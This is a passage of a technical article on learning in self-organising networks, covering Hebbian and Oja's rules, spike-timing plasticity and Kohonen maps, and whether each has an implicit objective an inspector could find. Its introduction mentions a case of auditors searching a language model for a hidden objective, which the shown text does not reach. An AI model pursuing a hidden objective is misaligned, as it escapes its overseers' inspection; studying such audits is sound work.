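# How behaviour arises in self-organising networks without explicit objectives, and how such networks can be inspected

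## Local rules, competition and the places an objective can be found

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers train most networks now in use, including language models, to improve an explicit objective, which is a quantity the designer specifies, such as an error score or a reward. Self-organising networks have no such objective. Each connection changes by a rule that uses only the signals at that connection, and in many designs the units compete to respond to each input.

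Networks without a stated objective are harder to inspect, meaning to examine for an explanation of what they do. An inspector who knows a network's objective can start by comparing its behaviour with that objective, but here the inspector must first find out whether anything in the system serves as one. The nine cases below include a rule for a single model neuron, robots, living neurons in a dish and a language model that auditors searched for a hidden objective.

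### Weights and gradient training

In an artificial neural network, a unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and sends out a number that depends on the total. In a brain, the units are neurons, the connections are synapses, and the signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes. Gerstner's *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity* explains that experimenters measure a synapse's weight by the voltage change that one incoming spike produces in the receiving cell. Learning in both kinds of network mostly means changing weights.

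Gradient training does this with a loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute the slopes for all the weights at once by working backwards from the error at the output.

In a chain of two connections, an input x passes through weight w to a middle unit and then through weight v to the output, so the output is v·w·x. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target t, its slope with respect to w is (v·w·x − t)·v·x. The correct change to w therefore depends on t and v, and neither is available at the connection that w describes. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) treats this as the central difficulty for theories of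 learning in brains, since a synapse can respond only to the chemical and electrical signals that reach it.

### Hebb's rule and its instability

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. He never wrote an equation. The simplest one that fits his words is

change in weight = step size × input activity × output activity

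Gerstner notes that the proposal is local, because only the two cells at the ends of the connection matter, and that it responds to correlation, because both cells must be active. Rules that are local in this sense are called local plasticity, and Hebbian learning is the kind that also strengthens a connection when both cells are active together. The equation has no term for a target or an error.

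The plain Hebbian rule is also unstable, because a stronger weight produces more correlated activity, which strengthens the weight again. If a connection has an input fixed at 1, an output equal to weight times input, and a step size of 0.1, each presentation increases the weight by 10%, and after 50 presentations it is about 117 times its starting value. *Learning with Delayed Synaptic Plasticity* (2019) describes the same loop decreasing the weight when the two activities have opposite signs.

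Modellers can limit the growth of weights in several ways. They can impose a ceiling, but if weights only ever rise, they all reach it and the network no longer distinguishes one input from another. They can also add a steady decay or, as in Oja's rule, a term that shrinks the weights as the output grows. The Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro rule instead strengthens a connection with an active input when the output is above a threshold and weakens it when the output is below. The threshold itself shifts with the unit's average activity.

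*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes most of these stabilisers as somewhat arbitrary impositions that can still profoundly influence what the network learns. Suppose two weights must sum to 1 and a Hebbian step has taken them to 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting an equal amount from each gives 0.7 and 0.3, while scaling both in proportion gives about 0.67 and 0.33. The results differ little after one step, but only subtraction changes the ratio between the weights. An inspector therefore needs to know which stabiliser a Hebbian network uses to know its full learning rule.

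### Spike timing

Spikes are so short that two almost never coincide, so a learning rule for spiking neurons needs a definition of "active together". Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is Hebbian learning in which the order and delay of two neurons' spikes determine whether their connection strengthens or weakens. In a protocol that Gerstner describes, an experimenter makes both neurons fire 60 spikes at 20 per second, with the receiving neuron always firing 10 milliseconds after the sending one. These three seconds of stimulation strengthen the connection for minutes or hours. If the receiving neuron fires first, the connection weakens.

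The usual equation has two branches. Write d for the time from the input spike to the output spike:

- if d is positive, change = A × exp(−d/τ)
- if d is negative, change = −B × exp(−|d|/σ)

A and B set the largest possible changes, while τ and σ set how fast the effect fades as the gap widens. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012) justify the rule in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* by noting that an input that regularly arrives just before a neuron fires may have helped to cause the firing. They also concede that most of the experiments were done in a dish and that the role of STDP in the intact brain is open to doubt. The order rule is not universal. *Timing to be precise?* lists synapses, including some in the striatum, deep in the brain, where an output spike followed by an input spike strengthens the connection.

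### Competition between units

Ten units that receive the same inputs and follow the same stabilised Hebbian rule can all end up with the same weights. *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) makes this point about Oja's rule, which works for a single neuron but needs added competition for several neurons to learn different features.

In competitive learning, units compete to respond to an input and the winners change most. In the strictest version, winner-take-all, the unit with the largest output moves its weights a little towards the current input and the other units don't change. Over many inputs, a winning unit's weights settle near the middle of the group of inputs it wins. An inspector can then read those weights as a typical member of the group, called the unit's prototype. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) uses a softer version, in which the softmax function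 converts a layer's outputs into shares that sum to one. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the leading unit learns most and the others still learn something.

Weights, like units, can compete. If a rule keeps the total strength of a unit's incoming connections roughly constant, one weight can grow only if others shrink.

Competition makes a learning rule less strictly local, because the units have to be compared with one another. Inhibitory connections could do this in a brain, while a simulation usually uses a line of code. The comparison is still much less than an objective, because it identifies the unit that responds most strongly to an input without measuring whether the response is useful.

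### Representation and behaviour

Gerstner gives an example with ten receiving neurons and 100 inputs, each input standing for a possible location of a stimulus. At the start all connections are equally weak, so each receiving neuron responds the same way to every location. After Hebbian learning, it responds to only a few locations, which make up its receptive field. The network has learned a representation, because inputs that used to produce the same response now produce different ones, but this has not changed anything outside the network.

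Behaviour needs outputs that act on something, such as a motor or a paddle in a video game. Often the action also changes what the network receives next, which creates a closed loop. Training such a system differs from training a classifier. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) points out that in control tasks the data cannot force the desired behaviour, because the model acts first and the reward or penalty comes afterwards. It describes STDP alone as insufficient for goal-directed learning and turns to three-factor rules, which combine the activity of the two neurons a synapse connects with a reward or error signal sent to the whole network.

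Some animal circuits seem to be divided in this way. The cerebellum and the insect mushroom body each have a large middle layer that re-codes sensory input and a much smaller output stage that adjusts behaviour. In the classical account, the middle layer is fixed and only the output synapses change, in response to signals that mark events such as an electric shock or a motor error. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the middle layer changes too, partly through stimulation alone and partly under reinforcement. The middle layer's representation may therefore already reflect what the animal found rewarding.

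A purely local rule can also do more in a closed loop than on a fixed set of inputs. The rule still strengthens connections between units that are active together, but the network's own actions now cause some of that joint activity. Several of the cases concern whether this can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without a reward signal.

### Three places to look for an objective

Some researchers doubt that local rules can achieve much by themselves. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as an account of what the cortex computes, on the grounds that it only extracts regularities of co-activation. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) adds that Hebbian rules and STDP cannot separate beneficial associations from harmful ones without further guidance. If these papers are right, a self-organising network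 that does something useful does so either because its rule happens to suit its inputs or because it has an objective that its description leaves out. Such an objective may be found in three places.

An objective may be written into the update rule, as it is in gradient training. A local rule can also contain one. *Generating functionals for computational intelligence* (2014), for example, derives a Hebbian rule by steepest descent on an objective function.

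A learning rule may have an implicit objective, which is a quantity that learning steadily improves although nobody wrote it into the rule. Oja's rule is the standard example of such a rule. Bredenberg and Savin test a proposed loss by multiplying the change in each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, then adding up the products. If the sum is negative and the changes are small, the loss falls.

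Someone may also apply an objective from outside the network, by choosing the rule. *Stable Lifelong Learning* (2021) notes that researchers often design local rules with evolutionary algorithms and, more recently, with backpropagation. In the networks of *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), every unit is either on or off, and the learning rule sets a weight to +1 or −1 according to the states of the two units it connects. Two units have four joint states, so only 16 such rules exist, and Hebb's is one of them. A designer who tries all 16 on a task and keeps the best has optimised for that task, but the task does not appear in the rule. An experimenter who runs twenty versions of a robot and reports only the one that walked has likewise selected for walking. Natural selection may have done the same for animals, for instance by supplying the value systems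 (built-in signals that mark some outcomes as good) in Edelman's theory of the brain.

Implicit objectives call for the most caution because they are easy to propose. Bredenberg and Savin show that an update which reduces one objective also reduces infinitely many similar ones, so choosing one reflects the theorist's preferences. At the extreme, one could say that a system's objective is to do exactly what it does, which is always true but explains nothing. An implicit objective is useful if it is simple and predicts something that nobody has yet observed. A Lyapunov function, a single number that never rises (or never falls) as a system runs, is a strict version of the idea, but even finding one may reveal little about what the behaviour is for. Some useful learning may also fit no objective well. Bredenberg and Savin's example is the Hopfield network, a memory model with a Hebbian rule,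 which they consider useful because of the stable patterns of activity that learning creates.

### What an inspector may hold

An inspector can use the network's local rules, its weights, the record of its training, and access to the environment in which it learned and acts.

Inspection can start with the weights, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the learning rule. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) compare seven Hebbian rules that all build on counts of how often units are active, alone and together. If two units are each active in half of the training patterns and active together in a quarter of them, as expected by chance, the plain Hebb rule gives their connection a weight of 0.25 and the covariance rule gives it zero. A zero under the covariance rule means that the units' activity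 was unrelated, whereas under the plain Hebb rule it would mean that they were never active together. Lansner and colleagues also trained a network on the same 60 patterns under different rules, and the weights changed in quite different ways during training.

The training record includes the inputs in order, the weights at different points during training and, ideally, the versions the designers discarded. Those discarded versions are often the only evidence of an objective applied from outside. How much of the record exists depends heavily on the kind of system. A simulation gives complete access to activity, stimuli and weights throughout learning, as Bredenberg and Savin observe, whereas any one experiment on living tissue reveals very little of what happens in the circuit.

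Access to the surroundings matters most in a closed loop, where the same rule and starting weights could produce different behaviour in a different body or game. An inspector who can change the surroundings, or cut the link between the network's outputs and its later inputs, can test whether the behaviour depends on the surroundings.

The same questions apply to each of the nine cases: what behaviour appeared, whether an objective was present in any of the three places, and what an inspector would have learned from the rule, the weights, the training record and the surroundings, each taken separately.

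## Oja's rule: a local rule with an implicit objective

Oja's rule stabilises Hebbian learning in a single model neuron. The rule has no target, error or score, but learning under it steadily improves a specific quantity that a short calculation can identify.

### From normalisation to a local rule

A neuron has a list of inputs x, a list of weights w and an output y = w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. Under plain Hebbian learning, the weights grow without limit. According to lecture slides from MIT, the squared length of the weight vector, w·w, rises at a rate proportional to y². One remedy is to divide all the weights by the vector's length after each Hebbian step, which keeps the length at 1. This isn't local, because the change to each connection depends on the strength of all the others.

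Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, derived a local substitute. Suppose w has length 1 and a Hebbian step adds s·y·x, where s is the step size. The new squared length is 1 + 2s·y² plus a term in s², so for small s the new length is about 1 + s·y². Dividing by this is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − s·y². Multiplying out and dropping terms in s² leaves

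change in w = s·y·(x − y·w)

The first part, s·y·x, is the Hebb rule. The second part, −s·y²·w, shrinks every weight, faster when the output is large. Each connection's update depends only on its own input, its weight and the shared output.

With weights w = (0.6, 0.8), an input of (1, 0) and a step size of 0.1, the output is 0.6 and Oja's rule moves the weights to about (0.638, 0.771). Applying the plain Hebbian update and then dividing the weights by their length would give (0.636, 0.771). The second weight fell even though its input was zero, so the connections compete. Oja suggested that real synapses might compete like this for a limited resource, such as receptor molecules or energy.

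### A quantity that never falls

Each input moves the weights only slightly, so the long-run result depends on the average change. Assume that the inputs average zero, and let C be their covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of input i times input j. Averaging Oja's rule over the inputs gives

dw/dt = Cw − (w·Cw)w

Here w·Cw is the average of y², which is the variance of the output.

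Anyone who finds a Lyapunov function for a system can tell which states come later than others without solving the equations, because its value only ever moves one way. Oja's rule has one in the Rayleigh quotient,

R = (w·Cw)/(w·w)

which is the variance the output would have if w were rescaled to length 1. R depends only on the direction of w. Its slope with respect to w is 2(Cw − Rw)/(w·w), and this slope is at right angles to w. The shrinking term in Oja's rule points along w, so it has no effect on R. The remaining term gives

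dR/dt = 2|Cw − Rw|²/(w·w)

A squared length can't be negative, so R never falls. It stops rising only where Cw = Rw, which means that multiplying by C stretches w without turning it. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the inputs vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component.

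Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated with variances 3 and 1, so C = diag(3, 1), and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then Cw = (1.8, 0.8) and R = 1.72. The average change is (0.768, −0.576), so one step of size 0.1 takes w to about (0.677, 0.742) and R to about 1.91. The maximum of R is 3, at w = (1, 0).

The length of w moves toward 1, because w·w changes at the rate 2(w·Cw)(1 − w·w), which is positive below length 1 and negative above it. Oja's theorem combines the two results. If C has a single largest eigenvalue, w converges to length 1 along its eigenvector, in whichever direction is closer to where it started, unless it starts at exactly right angles to that eigenvector. In the example, w = (0, 1) is such a start and stays where it is, although the slightest disturbance would set it moving. The theory also predicts the speed of convergence in the example, where the ratio of the second weight to the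 first shrinks as exp(−2t), with 2 being the gap between the eigenvalues, so it falls from 1.33 to 0.18 in one unit of time.

These results hold on average, but a single input can lower R. If the inputs (±√3, ±1) are equally likely, their covariance matrix is again diag(3, 1). A neuron that has reached (1, 0) and then receives (√3, 1) moves to about (1, 0.173), and R drops from 3 to 2.94. Oja's convergence result therefore uses a step size that shrinks towards zero during training. With a fixed step size, an inspector who plots R should expect it to fluctuate near its maximum.

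### Ran's classification

Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, uses Oja's rule as the main example in arguing that most of machine learning is scalar-reducible, meaning that some smooth function V of the learning process's state never rises during learning. A process is scalar-irreducible if no such function exists. Ran extends the argument to local rules such as STDP and self-organising maps, though Kohonen's map provably does not, in general, follow the gradient of any single energy function.

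The classification matters because a Lyapunov function limits what a system can keep doing. If every switch from one mode of behaviour to another lowers V by at least 1, and V starts 10 above its minimum, the system can switch at most ten times. Ran concludes that a system that reorganises itself indefinitely, under fixed rules and without outside prompting, must be scalar-irreducible.

Ran's proof for Oja's rule uses V = −(w·Cw)/2. Its rate of change is

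dV/dt = (w·Cw)² − |Cw|²

which Ran gives as negative without any condition on w. It is certain not to be positive only while w has length at most 1, because (w·Cw)² can be as large as |w|²·|Cw|². With C = diag(3, 1) and w = (√2, 0), the first term is 36 and the second is 18, so V rises. It climbs from −3 to −1.5 as the weights shrink back to (1, 0). The trouble is that V depends on the length of w as well as its direction.

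The conclusion about Oja's rule still holds, since R never falls, whatever the length of w. When every direction has some variance, a stricter version also holds, in which R − (1 − w·w)² rises whenever the average rule changes a nonzero w, whether by turning or resizing it. The classification needs some such strictness to mean anything, because a constant never rises, which makes every system scalar-reducible on the literal definition.

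Ran also built a small irreducible system, an oscillator whose slow parameters circle when accumulated "stress" passes a threshold. In simulation it switched repeatedly between quiet and oscillating states, while a version driven only by a gradient settled into one state. Ran lists the system's objective as "None". But the stress comes from a weighted "badness" score that rises when the system freezes, cycles repetitively or becomes monotonous. The designer chose that score and used it to switch learning on, so an inspector should at least consider it a candidate objective.

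### From one neuron to several

In a version of Oja's rule for several units, each unit's shrinking term depends on all the outputs. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (Tsuzuki and Ohki, 2025) reviews and extends the theory of this version. For ordinary covariance matrices, almost every starting point leads to the subspace of greatest variance, which for two units is a plane. The rule doesn't determine where in that subspace each unit's weights end up, so an inspector who reads one unit's weights as a meaningful feature may be seeing only an effect of where they started. Units that start with identical weights also stay identical.

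Another of Oja's rules removes this ambiguity by subtracting from each unit's update what earlier units have already captured. Liu and Liu (2022), in *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow*, show that its Lyapunov function is based on a weighted sum of the units' output variances, with the largest weight on the first unit. From typical starting weights, the first unit settles on the direction of greatest variance, the second on the next greatest, and so on. Although the two rules look alike, an inspector can interpret each unit separately only under the second.

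Additional connections can also destroy the ordering. In *Dynamics of Learning in Recurrent Feature-Discovery Networks*, Leen found that some networks designed to extract principal components have limit cycles at certain parameter settings, so their state can travel round the same loop indefinitely. No quantity determined by the state can rise all the way round such a loop, because it must return to its starting value.

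Even a valid Lyapunov function may not fully determine where the weights end up. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) makes this point about a related rule, the Oja-Brockett flow. When the resting states form a continuous set, the usual Lyapunov argument shows that the weights approach the set, but showing that they don't drift along it forever requires a further inequality.

### Objective functions for neural maps

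In a neural map, neighbouring neurons in one sheet connect to neighbouring neurons in another, as in the projection from the retina to a visual area of the brain. Modellers have proposed many local rules that could produce such maps. Wiskott and Sejnowski (1998), in *Constrained Optimization for Neural Map Formation*, classified ten published models by the objective function and constraints from which each rule could be derived. Several fit this scheme only approximately, and an eleventh, by Amari, does not fit it.

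The main term in these objectives is

½ × sum over all pairs of connections i and j of wᵢ·Dᵢⱼ·wⱼ

D is large when two connections start from inputs that tend to be active together and end on outputs that excite each other. The sum is therefore large when neighbouring inputs connect to neighbouring outputs. The constraints on the weights matter just as much. If only the total of all the weights is fixed, the best solution puts all the weight into one connection and the map collapses. Fixing the total for each neuron instead makes the same objective produce an ordered map.

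Wiskott and Sejnowski also give a test for whether a rule is the gradient of some objective. The effect of weight j on the rate of change of weight i must equal the effect of weight i on the rate of change of weight j. Oja's averaged rule fails this test. With C = diag(3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the two effects are −0.96 and −2.88. So Oja's rule does not follow the gradient of any function of the raw weights, even though R never falls. Tsuzuki and Ohki note that it does follow a gradient if w is confined to length 1. Some map models also fail the test in their original variables but pass after a change of variables, so a failed test doesn't establish that a rule lacks an objective.

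Whether the objective rises steadily also depends on how the weights are stabilised. With plain Hebbian growth and a fixed sum of weights, subtraction preserves the steady rise, but proportional scaling can lower the objective after the Hebbian step has raised it.

### Local rules derived from an objective

Similarity matching instead starts from an objective and derives Hebbian rules from it. The similarity of two inputs is their dot product. The network must represent each input with fewer numbers while keeping the similarity of every pair of outputs close to that of the corresponding inputs. The loss is the squared difference between the two similarities, averaged over all pairs. The best solution projects the inputs onto the same subspace of greatest variance that Oja's rules find.

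Computed directly, this loss would require a comparison of inputs that arrive at different times. Researchers avoided the comparison by rewriting the problem with two extra sets of variables, which turn out to behave like connection weights. Gradient steps on the rewritten problem give two local rules:

- Each connection from an input to an output moves towards the average product of their activities, which is Hebbian learning with a decay.
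- Each connection between two outputs moves towards the average product of those outputs and acts as inhibition. Units that are active together therefore learn to suppress each other, which is known as anti-Hebbian learning.

*Similarity Matching Networks* (Centorrino, Bullo and Russo, 2025) analyses a continuous-time version in which activity changes fastest, the connections between outputs more slowly and the connections from the inputs slowest. The paper proves that the two faster stages converge to their best values. Its proof for the slowest stage covers almost all starting points but rests on two conjectures, which are supported by numerical tests. The analysis also assumes that all the data are available at once. In all 500 simulated runs, which reduced inputs of ten numbers to three, the network reached the theoretical optimum.

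Similarity matching has an explicit objective, since researchers wrote down a loss and built the rules to reduce it. But no single connection computes that loss, and someone who saw only the two rules could think the network had no objective. The designers' notes would reveal the objective sooner than the weights would.

### What an inspector gains from R

With Oja's rule and the covariance matrix C, an inspector can predict the final weights, up to a reversal of sign, without looking at the network. The inspector needs both because the final weights depend on the inputs as well as the rule. If an engineer changes the units of the second input so that its values double, its variance rises from 1 to 4 and the neuron learns (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). If the inputs don't average zero, the rule finds the direction with the largest mean square, which may point towards the average input even if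 the inputs vary most in another direction. An inspector could detect both effects from a record of the inputs.

The prediction also assumes that C stays fixed. In a closed loop, C changes as the weights change, so the proof that R never falls no longer applies.

For weights of length 1, maximising the output's variance is the same as minimising the average squared error in reconstructing the inputs from the output. In the worked example, that error falls from 2.28 to 1 as R rises from 1.72 to 3. A neuron with the same weights can therefore be described as detecting variation or as compressing data, so R does not determine a purpose even for the learning itself.

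The direction of greatest variance may carry a useful signal or just the noise of a bad sensor. The output might drive a motor towards a light, drive it away from the light, or connect to nothing, and R would be the same in each case. Oja acknowledged that he had analysed the neuron "without any reference to its role in a nervous system". An inspector has to trace where the output goes to find that role.

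## Kohonen's self-organising map: order without a single objective

A neuron that follows Oja's rule finds one direction in its inputs. The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s, spreads many competing units over the inputs and arranges them so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Its rule is about as simple as Oja's, but nobody has found a single quantity that it improves in every case. There is a proof that, in general, the rule has no objective in the sense of an energy function whose slope the weights follow.

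### The algorithm

The units have fixed positions on a grid, usually a flat one with a few dozen to a few hundred units. Each unit j has a weight vector wⱼ, with one weight for each number in the input x. Training repeats two steps for each input:

1. Find the winner, which is the unit whose weight vector is nearest to x.
2. Move every unit j by s·h(j, winner)·(x − wⱼ).

Here s is the step size. The neighbourhood function h is 1 for the winner and smaller for units farther from it on the grid. A common choice is h = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the grid distance to the winner and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

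Suppose a chain has three units with one weight each: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. Let s be 0.5, and let h be 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its immediate neighbours and 0 for a unit two places away. An input of 0.7 is nearest to 0.8, so unit 2 wins and its weight moves halfway to the input, to 0.75. The weights of units 1 and 3 move a quarter of the way, to 0.25 and 0.475.

This chain has a fold, because the weights rise from unit 1 to unit 2 and then drop. Further inputs can remove the fold. If the next four inputs all equal 0.3, unit 1 wins each time and unit 2 moves a quarter of the way towards 0.3 each time, while unit 3 doesn't move. The weights end at about 0.297, 0.442 and 0.475, now in increasing order.

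In practice, both s and σ shrink during training. In *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, Kohonen (2013) recommends starting σ at about half the diameter of the grid and reducing it over roughly 1,000 steps, during which the order forms. The weights then need perhaps ten times as many steps to settle. He warns against letting σ reach zero, because the process can then no longer order the units.

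Like other competitive rules, this one is only partly local, because the neighbourhood function h depends on where the winner is. Kohonen reports that attempts to build this function from neural components alone have failed, and he thinks a chemical that spreads from highly active cells is a better biological candidate.

### When order is guaranteed

Once a chain is in order, no input can disorder it. Units closer to the winner along the chain move a larger fraction of the way to the input, so no unit overtakes another. Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, proved that a chain with one weight per unit also reaches an ordered state in finite time with probability one. They assumed a constant step size, a neighbourhood function that decreases with distance, and random inputs from a continuous distribution. They proved this by showing that from any starting weights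 some finite list of inputs would sort the chain, as the four inputs of 0.3 did above.

Ordering in finite time can still take long, because for some neighbourhood functions the map can stay for many steps in a resting state where the chain is folded.

The number of turns in the chain is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. Marie Cottrell and Jean-Claude Fort showed in 1987 that it never rises if h is 1 for the winner and its immediate neighbours and 0 for all other units. Erwin and colleagues point out that several later authors wrongly extended this result to every decreasing neighbourhood function. With the common bell-shaped function, the number of turns can rise at some steps, although it is usually more likely to fall or stay the same.

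Two-dimensional grids have no comparable guarantee. Suppose four units form a square, as do their weight vectors. If many inputs arrive near the middle, always slightly closer to one corner, the two units next to that corner move inward faster than the unit opposite it. Those two units end up closer to each other than to the opposite unit. Erwin and colleagues conclude that ordered states in higher dimensions are much more likely to persist than to break up, but can still break up, and they doubt that a strict proof of convergence is possible.

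### The proof that no single energy function exists

Erwin and colleagues asked whether the average movement of the weights could follow the slope of an energy function. If so, any two weights must affect each other's movement equally. Wiskott and Sejnowski also used this symmetry test.

The three-unit chain fails this test. With weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, unit 1 wins the inputs below 0.25, unit 3 wins those from 0.25 to 0.6, and unit 2 wins the rest. If unit 2's weight rises slightly, the border at 0.6 also rises and unit 2 wins fewer inputs. Unit 1 is a neighbour of unit 2 but not of unit 3, so high inputs pull unit 1 less often. If unit 1's weight rises instead, the border at 0.25 rises and some inputs shift from unit 3 to unit 1. Units 1 and 3 are both neighbours of unit 2, so unit 2's movement stays the same. Per unit of step size, the first effect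 is −0.125 and the second is 0.

Erwin and colleagues also ruled out a more general kind of energy function, whose slope the weights follow at a speed that varies with the state of the network. Write Fᵢ for the average movement of weight i and Fᵢⱼ for the effect of weight j on it. Every three weights must then satisfy

F₁(F₃₂ − F₂₃) + F₂(F₁₃ − F₃₁) + F₃(F₂₁ − F₁₂) = 0

In the example, the left side is about 0.03, so the chain fails this more lenient test too. Oja's averaged rule fails the symmetry test but passes this one, because multiplying its average change by exp(−w·w) gives exactly the gradient of ½(w·Cw)·exp(−w·w).

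Erwin and colleagues found a separate potential for each unit instead of one energy function. Unit j's potential is half the average of h(j, winner)·|x − wⱼ|², plus a usually small correction for the movement of the borders. On average, each unit moves down the slope of its own potential, but the potentials change whenever other units move, so their sum need not fall. The result is also fairly weak for units with a single weight, because the average movement of one number is always the slope of some function of that number. It is more informative for weight vectors, where such a function need not exist.

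The proof assumes continuous inputs, and Erwin and colleagues did the calculation for a chain of units with evenly spread inputs. This one counterexample shows that the rule has no energy function in general, though particular cases can have one. The most important exception is a finite data set, where the borders between units almost always run between data points. A small change in the weights then changes no winner, and the rule follows the slope of an energy function.

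Every real training set is finite, so the exception might seem to make the proof irrelevant. It doesn't, because the energy jumps whenever a border crosses a data point. Give each unit r a score for the input x:

score of r = sum over all units j of h(j, r)·|x − wⱼ|²

The energy is half the total of the winners' scores. In the example, an input of 0.6 lies exactly on the border between units 3 and 2. Its score is 0.06 if unit 3 wins and 0.185 if unit 2 wins, so lowering the border slightly raises the total score by 0.125. Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, attribute the lack of a smooth objective to these abrupt changes of winner. They add that the batch version of the map, which processes all the data before each update, has the same problem.

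Erwin and colleagues found that the finished map very nearly minimises the average of this score, but that the score is a poor guide to how a disordered map becomes ordered. It is therefore a reasonable implicit objective only for the last part of training.

### A changed winner rule that restores an objective

Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, removed the jumps by choosing the unit with the lowest score as the winner, instead of the unit nearest to the input. Two units now have equal scores at their border by definition, so the total doesn't jump when an input moves from one unit to the other. The average update then follows the slope of a true objective, which is half the average winning score.

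The change can alter even a single step. For the input 0.7 in the original chain, the scores of the three units are 0.365, 0.235 and 0.095. Unit 3 wins with the lowest score, although unit 2 is nearer to the input, and the weights become 0.1, 0.775 and 0.55 instead of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.475. Having only one neighbour lowers unit 3's score, but it would still win if each score were divided by the sum of its h values.

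Heskes and Kappen also proved that, for rules of this type, the average update is the slope of an objective only if the same error selects the winner and drives the update. Kohonen's rule meets this condition only when neighbours have no influence on each other, and that influence is what produces the map's order. Without it, the rule reduces to plain competitive learning, whose objective is the average squared distance between inputs and winners.

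A network that minimises an objective can still learn a poor map. Heskes and Kappen studied three units with evenly spread inputs and found that the objective had six minima when the influence between neighbours was weaker than about 0.082 on their scale. Two were ordered chains. The other four were folded chains with a worse score, and learning could get stuck in them. When the influence was stronger, the folded minima disappeared.

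*Convergence and Ordering of Kohonen's Batch Map* (Cheng, 1997) proves that the batch version converges under the Heskes-Kappen winner rule. It also shows that a disordered map becomes ordered once training passes through a state with only one or two distinct winners, which a broad neighbourhood can produce. The proof does not cover batch maps that choose the nearest unit as the winner, the version Kohonen recommends for practical work.

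Two programs that differ in one line can thus produce similar maps even though only one has an explicit objective, and an inspector would need the code to tell them apart. Even the repaired version has a fixed objective only while σ is fixed, because the score depends on h. As the neighbourhood shrinks during training, the objective changes, so early scores aren't comparable with later ones.

### Does the map have an implicit objective?

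Ran lists self-organising maps among the systems that implicitly optimise something, but gives a Lyapunov function only for Oja's rule. *Learning Beyond Optimization* (2026) makes the more careful claim that many such rules descend an implicit function "under certain assumptions".

Ran's formal definition is compatible with the proof by Erwin and colleagues. The definition requires only a smooth function that never rises, which can exist even without the kind of energy function they ruled out, one whose slope the weights follow. For example, if weights spiral into a resting point and keep getting closer to it, their distance from that point is a Lyapunov function, even though they never head straight for it. But in the summary table, Ran attributes "effective gradient dynamics" to local rules of this kind, which is wrong in general for Kohonen's map with continuous inputs.

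The number of turns in a chain doesn't establish Ran's classification of the map either. Ran's definition requires a smooth quantity, and this number isn't smooth. It never rises under one neighbourhood function, but it can rise under others. The classification is best treated as a conjecture.

### What an inspector can read off a map

When a map has settled, the weight vector of each unit j is a mean of the inputs, each weighted by h(j, winner). This vector is the unit's prototype, but it is not always a typical input. For example, if a unit wins no inputs, and one of its two neighbours wins inputs near 0 while the other wins equally many near 1, the unit settles near 0.5, where there may be no data.

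Distances between neighbouring prototypes show where the data divide into groups. A common display, the U-matrix, shades the grid by these distances, so a group appears as an area of short distances surrounded by longer ones.

Two common measures describe the quality of a map. Quantisation error is the average distance from an input to its winner's prototype. Topographic error is the share of inputs whose nearest and second-nearest units are not neighbours on the grid. For evenly spread inputs, the folded chain from the example compares as follows with a chain that has the same weights in order:

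| Weights of units 1, 2 and 3 | Distances between neighbours | Quantisation error | Topographic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.0875 | 45% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.0875 | 0% |

Quantisation error is calculated without using the grid, so it doesn't reveal the fold. An inspector who has only that number can't tell whether the map is in order.

Ubukata and colleagues use two other measures of order. Trustworthiness is high if inputs that are close on the map are also close in the data, and continuity is high if inputs that are close in the data stay close on the map. On points from a saddle-shaped surface, the batch map, which has no single objective, scored 0.9945 for trustworthiness and 0.9952 for continuity. Their method, which has one, scored 0.9986 and 0.9992 but had a higher quantisation error, 0.0102 against 0.0089. A third method, also with an objective,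 matched the batch map on order and had the lowest error, 0.0057. An explicit objective therefore made only a small difference to the order of the map on the saddle, although their method had the best average rank over 16 benchmark data sets.

For each method in the comparison, Ubukata and colleagues ran 100-trial searches for the settings that gave the highest average of trustworthiness and continuity. For the saddle, they ran five such searches and kept the model with the lowest quantisation error. The batch map in their results had therefore been optimised for order through its settings, although its update rule contains no such objective.

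The spread of the prototypes also gives some information about how common different inputs were, but not in proportion. Villmann, Seiffert and Wismüller explain in *Theory and Applications of Neural Maps* (2004) that the density of prototypes follows the density of the inputs raised to a power that generally isn't 1 for these maps. Counting the units that respond to one kind of input therefore doesn't give its share of the training data.

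### Tracing a prototype to its inputs

Kohonen's update can be rewritten as an average. If a is the step size times h, then

new weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × input

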